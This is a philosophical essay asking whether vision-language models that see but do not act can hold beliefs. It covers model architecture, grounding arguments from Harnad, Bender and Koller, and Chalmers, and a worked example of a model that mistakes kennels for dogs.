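# Whether perception without motor action grounds belief in vision-language models

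## What is a model that sees but does not act?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and produces text. Given a photograph of a harbour and a question about how many people are on the boat, it replies with a number or a sentence. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and search documents. These models grew out of large language models, which learn from text alone, and the best-known chatbots now accept pictures.

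Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether vision-language models have beliefs. An old objection to the idea that text-only models have beliefs is that their words connect only to other words. Vision-language models partly avoid this objection, because light from a real scene reaches a camera and the resulting pixels affect what the model writes. Here, a model "sees" only in this sense. In ordinary use, it only writes replies. It cannot turn to look at something, move closer or pick anything up. It therefore has more contact with the world than a text-only model but less than an animal, which makes it a useful case for asking how much of an animal's interaction with the world is necessary for belief.

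### How a picture becomes words

Vo's introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the usual design of a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model, and some mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models from Google DeepMind, illustrates the details with a deliberately tiny numerical example.

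Software resizes the picture to 96 by 192 pixels and cuts it into 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, three colour values for every pixel. The encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector, a new list of numbers that reflects what is in the patch, where it is in the picture, and what the other patches contain. The model then merges each three-by-three block of vectors into one, which leaves eight vectors.

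Those eight vectors go to the language model. The model already represents each text token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector, so the picture can join the same sequence as the user's question. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a small trained component, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses, and the image tokens come before the text tokens.

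From there the model does what any language model does. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. In Vo's notation, with t for the text tokens and v for the visual ones:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Without v, this is the formula for a text-only model. The next word may also depend on the picture, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the picture makes much difference.

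Gemma 4 can represent an image with between 70 and 1,120 tokens. On a test of questions about infographics, the largest model in the family scored 92.0 with 1,120 tokens per image and 82.8 with 280. In the standard design, the language model receives these tokens but not the pixels, so it cannot recover detail lost in encoding.

A few recent models have no separate encoder and feed lightly processed image patches straight to the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) examined two of them in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, changing a picture's caption barely changed the picture's internal representation through the first 12 of 48 layers. After that, the caption began to affect it. The early layers had in effect become an encoder during training.

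Sound is processed in a similar way, and Gemma 4 takes it in 40-millisecond slices. Models generally receive video as a series of still images. The model in *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) starts from about one frame per second and encodes each frame as an image. *WeMM-Video* (2026) describes a system that interleaves visual and sound tokens in chronological order, with written timestamps between them.

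Training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they do not change in ordinary use. Gemma 4's training data stops at January 2025, so its weights contain nothing about later events. Information about the present case has to come from the context, which consists of the image tokens, the question, and the words the model has produced so far. The context is lost when the conversation ends unless an outside program has saved it. If a model has the general opinion that bowls hold food, that opinion must be stored in the weights, while the information that this particular bowl is behind this particular chair can only be in the context.

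### What counts as a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief, roughly, as the attitude of taking something to be the case, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk. This is more ordinary than faith or settled conviction. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it in nearly the same way in *Belief*, an entry in a newer encyclopedia of cognitive science. For machines, a slightly fuller description helps: a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, can be false, responds to evidence, and affects what its holder infers, says or does. "State" covers both a stored item and a standing tendency, and the "or" leaves open whether saying things is enough for belief.

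Representationalism, one of two broad views of belief, holds that a belief is something internal with a certain role. For example, when Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, something in Kai's head comes to stand for that fact, and Kai can then use it in reasoning, planning and conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view.

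On the rival view, belief depends on the pattern of behaviour, and the machinery behind it is incidental. The same entry gives the example of Rudolfo, a visitor from space who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what, if anything, is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. Within this view, dispositionalists identify belief with a set of tendencies to act and react. Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that something has beliefs if an observer can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

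Many philosophers on both sides of this divide also describe belief by its typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light normally produces the belief that the shirt is red. Someone who believes something and has no reason to hide it will tend to assert it. Someone who wants a result and believes that an act would bring it about will tend to form an intention to perform that act. A vision-language model has at least an outward counterpart of the path from looking to asserting, but the path from wanting to acting is more problematic.

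The pattern view can be tested from outside. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of language models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions or bets. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from its answers to one group of questions, then used that number to predict its answers to the rest. The predictions ranked the most capable models' answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

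That is decent evidence that the word "belief" is useful for predicting what capable models will do, at least on yes-or-no matters described in text. Smolin and Wilder expressly set aside whether the interpretationist is right about what belief is, and a representationalist could accept all their results and still ask what inside the model carries the belief. The study also used no pictures, so it cannot show what seeing adds.

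Smolin and Wilder also ask who the believer would be. It could be the base model, meaning the weights, or a single instance, meaning the weights together with one context. They found that the inferred beliefs shifted as a model reasoned through a case, which sometimes makes the instance the better candidate. For beliefs about a pictured scene, the instance looks like the only serious candidate, because the weights are the same whatever the picture shows.

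### A sentence, a photograph and a dog

Suppose a bowl sits on a kitchen floor, half hidden by a chair, and we want to know whether there is food in it.

| | Text-only model | Vision-language model | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives | A sentence: there is a bowl behind the chair | A photograph that shows the chair and the rim of the bowl | Light, smells and sounds from the kitchen |
| What connects it to the bowl | Whoever wrote the sentence | A camera, and whoever pointed it | The dog's own eyes and nose |
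| How it could find out more | Ask | Ask, or get another photograph | Walk round the chair |
| What it could do to the bowl | Nothing, except through someone else | Nothing, except through someone else | Push it, or empty it |

The text-only model knows something about bowls. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare a word to an index into a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the indices and the relations among them, so a model can learn from text which things are alike and how they combine. On their account, text lacks the content of the entries, which people get through their senses and the model has to infer from neighbouring entries. They compare the model to people born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but differs on colour.

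A photograph records some details that the sentence leaves out, such as the shade of the bowl and its distance from the chair, without anyone having to think of them. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, counts this as real progress but calls it a very narrow kind of grounding (whatever connects a symbol to the thing it is about). Vision is only one sense, and these models are mostly passive. They do not explore a place or seek out information.

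A dog that walks to its food differs from a vision-language model in more than movement. The dog is also hungry, can smell the food, remembers yesterday's dinner and has something to lose if it is wrong. Anyone who argues that belief needs action has to show that the walking itself matters, apart from these other differences.

### Three meanings of "action"

Much of the disagreement turns on what counts as acting, and the word has at least three meanings here.

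The broadest definition of action includes producing words. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that for interpretationists, and for dispositionalists whose accounts leave out conscious experience, what a being believes depends on its dispositions to act, including its verbal behaviour. By this standard, every chatbot acts. That leaves little to argue about, so it is better to treat verbal behaviour separately and ask whether belief requires any other kind of action.

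Choosing where to look is also a kind of action. Philosophers call an act done to find something out an epistemic action, and roboticists have a related notion, active perception, which *I-Perceive* (2026) defines as an agent's ability to control its sensors to get information relevant to its task. A model that receives a photograph has no such control, since somebody else chose the view. It may have a weaker substitute. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exam for Active Observers* that although the model encodes an image only once, it can shift its attention among the image tokens as it reasons, somewhat as a person's gaze moves over a painting. They built 17 kinds of task that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle. The best model they tried, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent of the items, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Developers have released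 stronger models since, so these results show the size of the gap only as of mid-2026.

Some systems go further and edit the picture. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes a Google model that writes short programs to crop, enlarge or rotate an image, with the result added to its context for inspection. The model can choose where to look, but only within an existing picture, so it cannot see what the chair hides.

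The remaining sense of action is motor action, movement by which a system changes its surroundings or its own position in them. The dog that walks round the chair performs a motor action and an epistemic action at once, and in animals the two nearly always occur together. Robots can separate them further. In the system of *Look Before You Act* (2026), one component takes an instruction and a view of the scene and proposes a path of 30 camera positions. Another component, trained on different data, starts to handle objects only after the robot has settled on a viewpoint. Looking still requires moving the camera, but it need not disturb anything. Someone who argues that belief requires action could therefore mean much less than the ability to handle objects.

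### A way of using a model

In 2026, the same model is often both a vision-language model and an agent. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, describes it as a vision-language model that takes in text and images and produces text. The same report lists tool use among the model's features and reports a leading score on a test of how efficiently agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments.

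Both descriptions are accurate because the model acts by writing text. In an example from the Gemma 4 report, a user wants a train ticket to Rome, and the model writes a line that names a search function and gives Athens as the origin and Rome as the destination. A separate program can then read that line and run the search. Models operate computers the same way. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explained that with suitable software the model could move a cursor, click and type. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Gains Native Computer Use for Real-World AI Automation* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the same ability for browsers, mobile apps and desktops. By September, *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026) called the problem mostly solved, based on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

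It is debatable whether a click is a motor action. Only a cursor moves, but the click can buy a ticket, and the next screenshot will show the result. The clearest case of a model that sees but does not act is one that receives images and produces text that no program acts on. But if the model was trained as an agent, its weights retain what it learned from acting, so removing its tools for one conversation does not make it a model that has never acted.

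Could a model in that arrangement believe something about what it is shown, or does belief also require the capacity to act? Two proposed requirements for belief bear most directly on this question. According to arguments from grounding, the model's states must connect to the bowl itself, and not only to other words or to an outside reader's interpretation. Davidson argues from triangulation, in which two creatures respond to a common object and to each other's responses to it, that belief requires a shared object of thought. On this view, something must make the model's answer about the bowl rather than about the pattern of pixels in the file.

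## What do grounding arguments ask for beyond text?

In the best-known grounding argument, someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives two versions. In the first, the learner already speaks another language and might succeed, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. In the second, the learner has no first language and could not succeed, because each entry leads only to other entries and never to what the words are about. Harnad adds in a note that the task would be just as impossible with all of Chinese literature available.

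His target was the AI of the time, programs that manipulated symbols according to rules about their shapes. People could read the output as being about horses or houses, but only because the symbols already meant something to them. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on a reader. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still uses the dictionary example to explain why text is ungrounded.

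Grounding arguments exclude text-only models on the premise that they have only symbols to learn from. A vision-language model also learns from images, such as photographs of horses, so the premise is false for it. This does not show that the model's word "horse" is grounded. Harnad thought that connecting a camera to a symbol system would leave the hard part undone, which is picking out the things the symbols are about from everything that reaches the sensors.

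### Telling things apart and handling them

His remedy relies on two kinds of representation that are not symbols. An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern an object projects onto the senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can compare icons to discriminate, which means telling two horses apart or judging how alike they are. It cannot yet tell which things are horses, because there are too many icons and they blend into one another. For that it needs a categorical representation, which is an icon reduced to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and other things it might confuse them with. The system can then identify a horse, which means giving it the right name. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, the description "horse with stripes" would let someone recognise a zebra at first sight.

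Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn categories from icons paired with their names, which is not far from training on captioned photographs. He did not think the names would mean anything at that stage, because the image in a camera does not mean the object in front of it, and a set of labels is only an inert taxonomy until the system can combine them into descriptions. He doubted that the networks of 1990 could do this unaided, so he proposed a hybrid of network and symbol system. Current vision-language models do combine words into descriptions, whatever the mechanism, and look like decent candidates for the remedy as he stated it.

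That remedy hardly involves movement. Harnad lists manipulating things among the human capacities that a theory has to explain, but he sets motor skills aside in a footnote, assuming that the sensory account will carry over to them. He also predicts there that motor grounding will matter just as much as sensory grounding. The paper therefore contains two standards. The behavioural test in the conclusion is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, and it doesn't mention manipulating them. The other standard, introduced in another footnote, is the Total Turing Test, which a machine passes only if it has the full range of human capacities, robotic as well as linguistic. According to Harnad, a machine that passed would be grounded. That makes passing sufficient for grounding but not necessary, so a vision-language model could fail the Total Turing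 Test and still meet the standard in the conclusion.

In a later commentary on Alan Turing's 1950 paper about thinking machines, Harnad distinguishes two tests. T2 requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person by email for a lifetime. T3, which he favours, adds everything people do with their senses and bodies. He argues that a T2 pen-pal would give itself away if it could never comment on the family photos enclosed with a letter. A vision-language model can comment on the photos, but Harnad also mentions going to see whether the moon is visible tonight, and unearthing truffles and then explaining how. Looking for the moon is only an epistemic action, and the model could answer if somebody sent it a picture of the sky, but unearthing truffles requires digging.

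Harnad (2024) argues in *Language Writ Large* that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, and that the grounding words get from other words depends on the direct kind. He also uses John Searle's Chinese room to argue that T3, the robotic Turing test, differs in kind from T2, the text-only version. In that thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program by hand and produces good Chinese replies without understanding them. Harnad argues that nobody could carry out everything a robot does in this way, because sensing and moving are more than computation.

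Whether this argument applies to vision-language models depends on what counts as part of the system. A picture reaches the model as a list of numbers, and Searle could do the arithmetic on those numbers and write a correct caption without seeing the picture, so the argument seems to apply to the model. But Searle could also do the arithmetic on the numbers that a robot's sensors send to its computer. The robot is exempt only because its sensors count as part of it. If the camera counts as part of the vision-language model, the model is exempt too. The argument therefore gives no separate reason to think that movement matters.

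### Intentions and goals

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, start from what a model has to learn from. (NLU is natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page, bytes in a text file and movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller describe two relations. The first pairs expressions with communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. In their account, to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The second relation pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. They claim that a system trained only on form doesn't have enough information to learn either relation.

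Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict how one of them replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with vague praise. When she is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help her.

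The octopus argument's prediction about performance has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model, and got a useless reply. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that later models often answer such questions plausibly, and they change the story so that the castaways might never notice the swap. It is still true that the octopus has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a row of objects.

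The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learns only from text messages, could probably pick out a coconut if it also had a camera on the beach. A vision-language model is likewise not trained only on form, because pixels that show coconuts are not form, although pixels that show printed words are. Still, a photograph of a coconut does not show what anyone intends by mentioning one. Captions help, since they are examples of what people say about a scene that the model also receives. But Bender and Koller think that recovering intents requires a way to form and test hypotheses about them, and a fixed collection of captioned pictures allows no tests. Conversation would allow such tests, and it does not require a body.

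Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, come closer to requiring one. On their account a word points to a concept, and perceptual and motor mechanisms connect the concept to the world. They were asking whether text-trained models could serve as theories of how people represent word meaning, so a model could fall short of their standard and still have beliefs of some unhuman sort. Their standard is useful anyway, because it consists of five separate abilities:

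- describing a scene, or understanding a description of it ("That knife is in the wrong place")
- choosing words to express a desire, goal or plan ("I am looking for a knife to cut the butter")
- responding properly to instructions ("Pick up the knife carefully")
- producing and understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- changing one's beliefs on being told something, such as that dolphins are mammals

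A text-only model can't describe its surroundings because it can't see them, and adding a camera fixes that. Combining concepts in new ways and changing beliefs don't obviously require a camera. Instructions vary in what they require. In Lake and Murphy's examples, finding an object that is not the small ball needs only a reply in words, whereas picking up a knife needs a hand. A camera also can't give a model desires, such as wanting butter.

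If all five abilities are necessary, a vision-language model still fails, partly because it has no body and partly because it has no desires. It is less clear that motor action is needed to connect words to things. In Lake and Murphy's example, seeing a dog activates the concept of a dog, and the result may be a remark about the dog or an action such as petting it. If a remark is enough, perception connects the word to the dog before any action starts.

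### Five kinds of grounding

These arguments use "grounding" for things as different as picking out a horse, recovering what a speaker intends, and handing someone a knife. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of the word.

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it, since both connect to the city.
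- Sensorimotor grounding connects a concept to representations of sensing and moving, as when "football" is tied to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a kicked ball and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Asking someone to repeat a garbled sentence is an example.
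- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, an early medical program, compared a patient's symptoms with a database of facts and rules about blood infections.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects a system's representations to the world, while the other four kinds connect representations to other representations. Their criticism also applies to Harnad's remedy. An icon of a horse is one more item inside the system, and something has to make it stand for the horse. Vectors in a neural network have the same problem, since they could be connected only to one another, like words in a dictionary. Harnad partly answers this by saying that a causal connection runs from the object through the senses to the category. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that causal connections matter, but they also require a suitable history of learning or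 selection, and conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

They support the distinction between sensorimotor and referential grounding with a thought experiment. Millions of people wear an implant from birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings from what came before. The network's connection between "football" and kicking would be about as rich as possible. But it would have learned from other people's interactions with the world, much as a language model learns from other people's sentences, so its sensorimotor grounding would not guarantee referential grounding.

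The recordings in this story include movement, but if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, training a vision-language model on data about movement would not by itself give it referential grounding. Anyone who thinks these models lack grounding because they lack action must mean acting itself, and must explain what acting contributes that a perfect record of it would not. The recordings would still be valuable. Coelho Mollo and Millière say such data carry far more information about the structure of the world than captions or plain text, though both researchers regard this as a difference of degree.

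### Could something think without senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that thought in general needs sensory grounding. The announcement of the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' March 2023 public debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, lists him among the speakers for "no" and Lake among those for "yes". In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reduces the case against language models to two premises: that language models lack sensory capacities, and that genuine thought requires such capacities. Together they imply that language models lack genuine thought.

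He attacks the second premise, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It says that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time has been able to sense at that time or earlier. The thesis bears directly on whether models have beliefs, because "thinking" includes believing. It also covers every possible thinker, whereas Thomas Aquinas accepted it for humans but not for angels. He defines "sensing" broadly, as any one of the following: input from the environment, sensory experience, or analog, picture-like representation.

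One counterexample would refute the thesis, and Chalmers offers the pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. A precursor is the floating man, imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. The man comes into existence in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart, so that he perceives nothing, yet he would affirm that he exists. Because the floating man still has eyes he could use, Chalmers instead imagines an AI system without inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers argues that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a defeater, a specific reason to think otherwise.

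The main objection to the possibility of a pure thinker, a being that thinks but cannot sense, would be that thinking has a hidden essence. Investigation might show that all real thinking involves some underlying state that requires the capacity to sense, in which case the pure thinker would be doing something that only resembles thinking. Chalmers considers five views that might lead to this conclusion. They hold that all concepts are partly sensory, or that all thinking partly consists in relations to the environment, in active use of outside tools, in bodily processes, or in motor action. He finds it plausible that some thinking is like this, but sees little support for the claim that all of it is.

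Chalmers adds that his arguments would work just as well if the sense-thought thesis were about "sensorimotor" instead of "sensory" capacities, since the pure thinker can neither see nor move. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action, but finds it much less plausible that it requires the capacity for bodily action. If thought is possible without either sensory capacities or the capacity for bodily action, then lacking only the second cannot rule out thought in a system that sees.

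Thought would still be much poorer without senses. A pure thinker could not fully possess the concept of red. At best it would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows the physics of colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. It could not think "this" or "that" about an object in front of it, because such thoughts depend on perceiving the object. It would arguably also lack part of our concept of space, and any direct way to think about a particular person, such as Barack Obama.

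Language would restore some of this. Chalmers describes a second being, the pure thinker/talker, which understands and produces language but has no other senses. It could pick up the name "Obama" from people whose use of it traces back to the man. If someone told it "that person is hungry", it could even borrow the speaker's "that" to refer to the same person, but it would still not fully grasp red.

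A being without bodily action would lose different capacities from one without senses. If it could not perceive its own body and movements, it would arguably not fully possess concepts such as walking, dancing and singing, and would not know how to ride a bicycle. On this division, the belief that this bowl is blue requires sensory capacities but no practical ones, so a system that really saw the bowl could have that belief without ever having moved.

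Chalmers doubts that a model with image input really sees. Image files come from the environment, but so does text. They are normally digital, so they don't supply analog representation. It is far from obvious that they produce sensory experience, which depends partly on whether such models are conscious. Chalmers (2023) calls the inputs "quasi-sensory" in his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* His inclusive definition of sensing requires only one of these three features, so image input counts, but so does text input. If a full concept of red requires the experience of red, a model with a camera may still lack that concept, as Mary did before she saw red.

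### From conceivable to possible

The pure thinker is easy to imagine partly because it is described as judging that one plus one is two. Without that description, we would picture a machine going through a series of states that someone could interpret as arithmetic. Harnad asked whether such states mean anything apart from the interpretation. Someone who shares his worry can say that they imagined the machine but were only told that it thinks.

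Arithmetic is a favourable case for Chalmers, though, because the meaning of "two" or "plus" may depend entirely on relations to other such concepts. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that logical words such as "and" and "or" need only structure. Chalmers's example therefore probably holds up, but the same defence isn't available for "bowl", whose meaning doesn't depend only on relations to other concepts.

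Theories that tie belief to behaviour raise another difficulty, not among Chalmers's five. A being with no outputs has no behaviour for an observer to interpret, so an interpretationist could deny that a pure thinker with beliefs is conceivable. The thinker/talker avoids this problem if talking is enough behaviour. Replacing "sensory" with "sensorimotor" does not settle whether it is.

The largest limitation of Chalmers's argument is its scope. A single thinker without senses or movement would refute the claim that all belief requires them, but not the claim that a belief about a particular bowl behind a particular chair does. Chalmers largely accepts this narrower claim for the senses. For motor action, he has shown only that belief in general doesn't require it. He separates what a thinker loses without senses from what it loses without action, which suggests that the belief about the bowl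 doesn't require action. But this assumes that one can see without moving, which enactive theories of perception deny.

### Text as a perceptual signal

Chalmers also asks what images add, since text and images both reach a model as sequences of numbers and the model processes them in similar ways. A powerful text-only model could take in a picture encoded as text. Chalmers leans tentatively towards the view that both kinds of model can have sensory representations. The alternatives are that neither does, or that only the model with image input does, because images play a different role in it.

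Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Perception begins with receptivity to a signal, such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. Yetman argues that human-written text carries enough information about the world to be another such signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. If so, symbols can be grounded without images, although receptivity to text would not make the models perceivers.

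Some evidence suggests that text carries a surprising amount of perceptual structure. In an experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical red, green and blue values. The model then produced good values for other colour words. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough for reference, because a matching structure is too easy to find. Still, the result suggests that the dictionary learner could get further than we would expect from the thought experiment.

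Still, a sentence about a bowl depends on what the writer noticed, believed and decided to mention, while the light reflected from the bowl does not. Yetman's argument is therefore more convincing for general knowledge of bowls than for beliefs about a particular bowl that nobody has described.

Each argument can now be set against what perception without motor action provides:

| Argument | What it demands | Does perception alone meet it? |
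|---|---|---|
| Harnad: dictionary | Something to learn from besides symbols | Yes |
| Harnad: icons and categories | Discriminating and identifying things, then combining their names into descriptions | Largely, given language as well |
| Harnad: Total Turing Test | All human capacities, linguistic and robotic | No |
| Bender and Koller | A way to learn how expressions relate to communicative intents | Partly; images show things but not intentions |
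| Lake and Murphy | Words tied to perception, action, desires and goals | Partly; it allows description of a scene but supplies no desires and no hands |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Referential grounding | Not by itself; a body is not sufficient either |
| Chalmers: thought in general | Neither senses nor motor action | Nothing to meet |
| Chalmers: full colour concepts, perceptual "this" and "that" | Senses | Yes, if image input counts as the right kind of sensing |
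| Chalmers: practical concepts | Perception of one's own body and bodily action | No |
| Yetman | Receptivity to a signal that carries information about the world | Yes, but text alone may already meet it |

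## Does an image connect a model to the thing pictured?

When someone photographs a dog and a vision-language model replies "dog", the word seems to have some connection to the animal. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) doubts that this is the right kind of connection for belief. He holds that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world. A text-only model has no outside reality to check its words against. Shanahan asks whether a user's picture could serve as that reality, and concludes that for most models of the time it could not.

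His reason is that those models were frozen, meaning their weights no longer changed after training had given them a statistical record of which words go with which images. He concludes that the relation between the picture and the model's words is "mere correlation", while the relation between the world and people's words about it is causal. Given a picture of a dog, a model might write "dog" because of something that often appears near dogs, such as a kennel, and it might write "dog" again for a picture of an empty kennel.

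### What causes the word

Taken literally, the claim about mere correlation looks wrong. The dog reflects light into the camera, the light sets the pixel values, and the pixels affect the probability of each word. If the dog had left before the photo was taken, the pixels would have been different and, with a decent model, so would the reply. Shanahan grants in a footnote that the model's computation has a causal structure, but denies that this amounts to a causal relation between words and the things people take them to be about. That is true of the computation on its own, but the computation is only the last part of a causal chain that began with the dog.

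The kennel example illustrates a different problem. If the kennel makes the model write "dog", then something in the yard did cause the word, but it was the wrong thing. People have this problem too. Someone who recognizes a friend by her red coat will eventually mistake a stranger in a similar coat for her.

Shanahan's objection is stronger if it rests on the model being "frozen". The person who waved at the stranger will look at faces next time, but a frozen model will keep calling empty kennels dogs. He contrasts such models with an imaginary one that makes guesses about an image, checks them against the image (perhaps by asking a person), and adjusts its weights to stop making the false statements. He says talk of belief would be "less problematic" for that model. He seems to want a model's words to be correctable against the world, and a causal chain from dog to word doesn't guarantee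 that.

A user can still correct a frozen model within a conversation, though. If the user sends a second photograph, taken from the other side of the kennel, the model may well change its answer. The correction disappears with the context, so the next user will get the same mistake. This matters less for a belief about this yard, which belongs to one instance that the user can correct, than for a general confusion between dogs and kennels. That confusion is in the weights, so only more training can correct it.

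Shanahan also points out that when a model reports a dog, there may not be one. This shouldn't count against the model having beliefs, since any belief can be false. A more serious worry is that the report may have nothing to do with dogs in particular. This is a matter of degree, because a model's reports can be more or less closely connected to dogs.

### The kennel detector

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pictures, and a very simple model answers "dog" whenever it detects a kennel and "no dog" otherwise.

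| What the picture shows | Number of pictures | Kennel detector's answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and kennel | 480 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog alone | 20 | No dog | No |
| Kennel alone | 20 | Dog | No |
| Neither | 480 | No dog | Yes |

The kennel detector gets 960 of 1,000 pictures right, or 96 percent, but it gets none of the 40 pictures that show a dog without a kennel or a kennel without a dog. A model that responds to dogs but makes random errors on 4 percent of pictures of every kind also scores 96 percent overall, and it gets about 38 of those 40 right. Anyone who sees only the overall scores will think the two models are equally good at finding dogs.

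The same arithmetic applies during training. With this collection, a model that switched from detecting kennels to detecting dogs would gain at most four percentage points, so training favours the switch only weakly. With 250 pictures of each kind, the kennel detector would do no better than chance, and training would strongly favour the switch. If the collection held only pictures with both or neither, the two strategies would score the same on every picture, so no amount of training on them could favour dogs over kennels.

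An animal can walk over to the kennel and look inside to get a view that helps it tell the kennel from the dog. A model that only receives pictures can't do this, but people can supply such views by photographing a dog on a beach or filming one as it leaves its kennel and trots out of the yard. Varied pictures therefore give a model some of what an animal gains by exploring.

Pictures may do quite a lot to help a model separate dogs from the things that tend to accompany them, such as kennels, leads, lawns, balls and owners. Ten such things, each present or absent, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. No collection of pictures will cover all these combinations evenly, but it doesn't need to, because one picture of a dog alone on a beach separates dogs from kennels, lawns and leads at once.

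The harder case is something that nearly always appears alongside the pictured thing and that nobody has thought about. A confused animal can examine whatever confuses it, but the pictures in a fixed collection aren't chosen to address the model's mistakes. Someone has to do the checking, but it doesn't have to be the model. Developers can partly make up for the gap by looking for the model's mistakes and adding pictures that target them.

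### Information and history

An internal state that responds to kennels carries information about kennels. In the collection above, it also carries information about dogs, since 480 of the 500 kennels have a dog beside them. Counting pictures doesn't settle what would make the state about one and not the other, or whether responding to an empty kennel is a mistake about dogs or a correct response to a kennel.

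The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière singled out referential grounding as the kind that connects a representation to the world. They offer two conditions for it, and in the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) they take both from teleosemantics. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to track.

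One condition is that the state carries information about the thing it represents. It has to correlate with that thing, and a causal chain, which can be long and indirect, has to produce the correlation, as fire produces smoke. So the correlation that Shanahan considered insufficient meets half of these philosophers' requirements if it has the right cause. In their 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the system has to use the information. Without this restriction, representations would be everywhere, because every effect carries information about its cause.

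The other condition is that evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. Biologists explain the function of hearts similarly. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept past animals with hearts alive. The history condition makes room for error. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them for that reason. The Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn, can activate these neurons when there is no edge. They then misrepresent, because they have failed at their function. Without that history, they would just be neurons that respond to edges and to certain drawings, and neither response would be an error.

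The history condition suggests an answer for the kennel detector. If training kept a state because it helped the model answer correctly about dogs, then the state is mistaken when it responds to an empty kennel. But Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that theories in this family differ in how much weight they give to causal links and to history. On a theory that gives great weight to the causal link, the state could correctly represent kennels, and the error would come later, when the model turns "kennel" into "dog".

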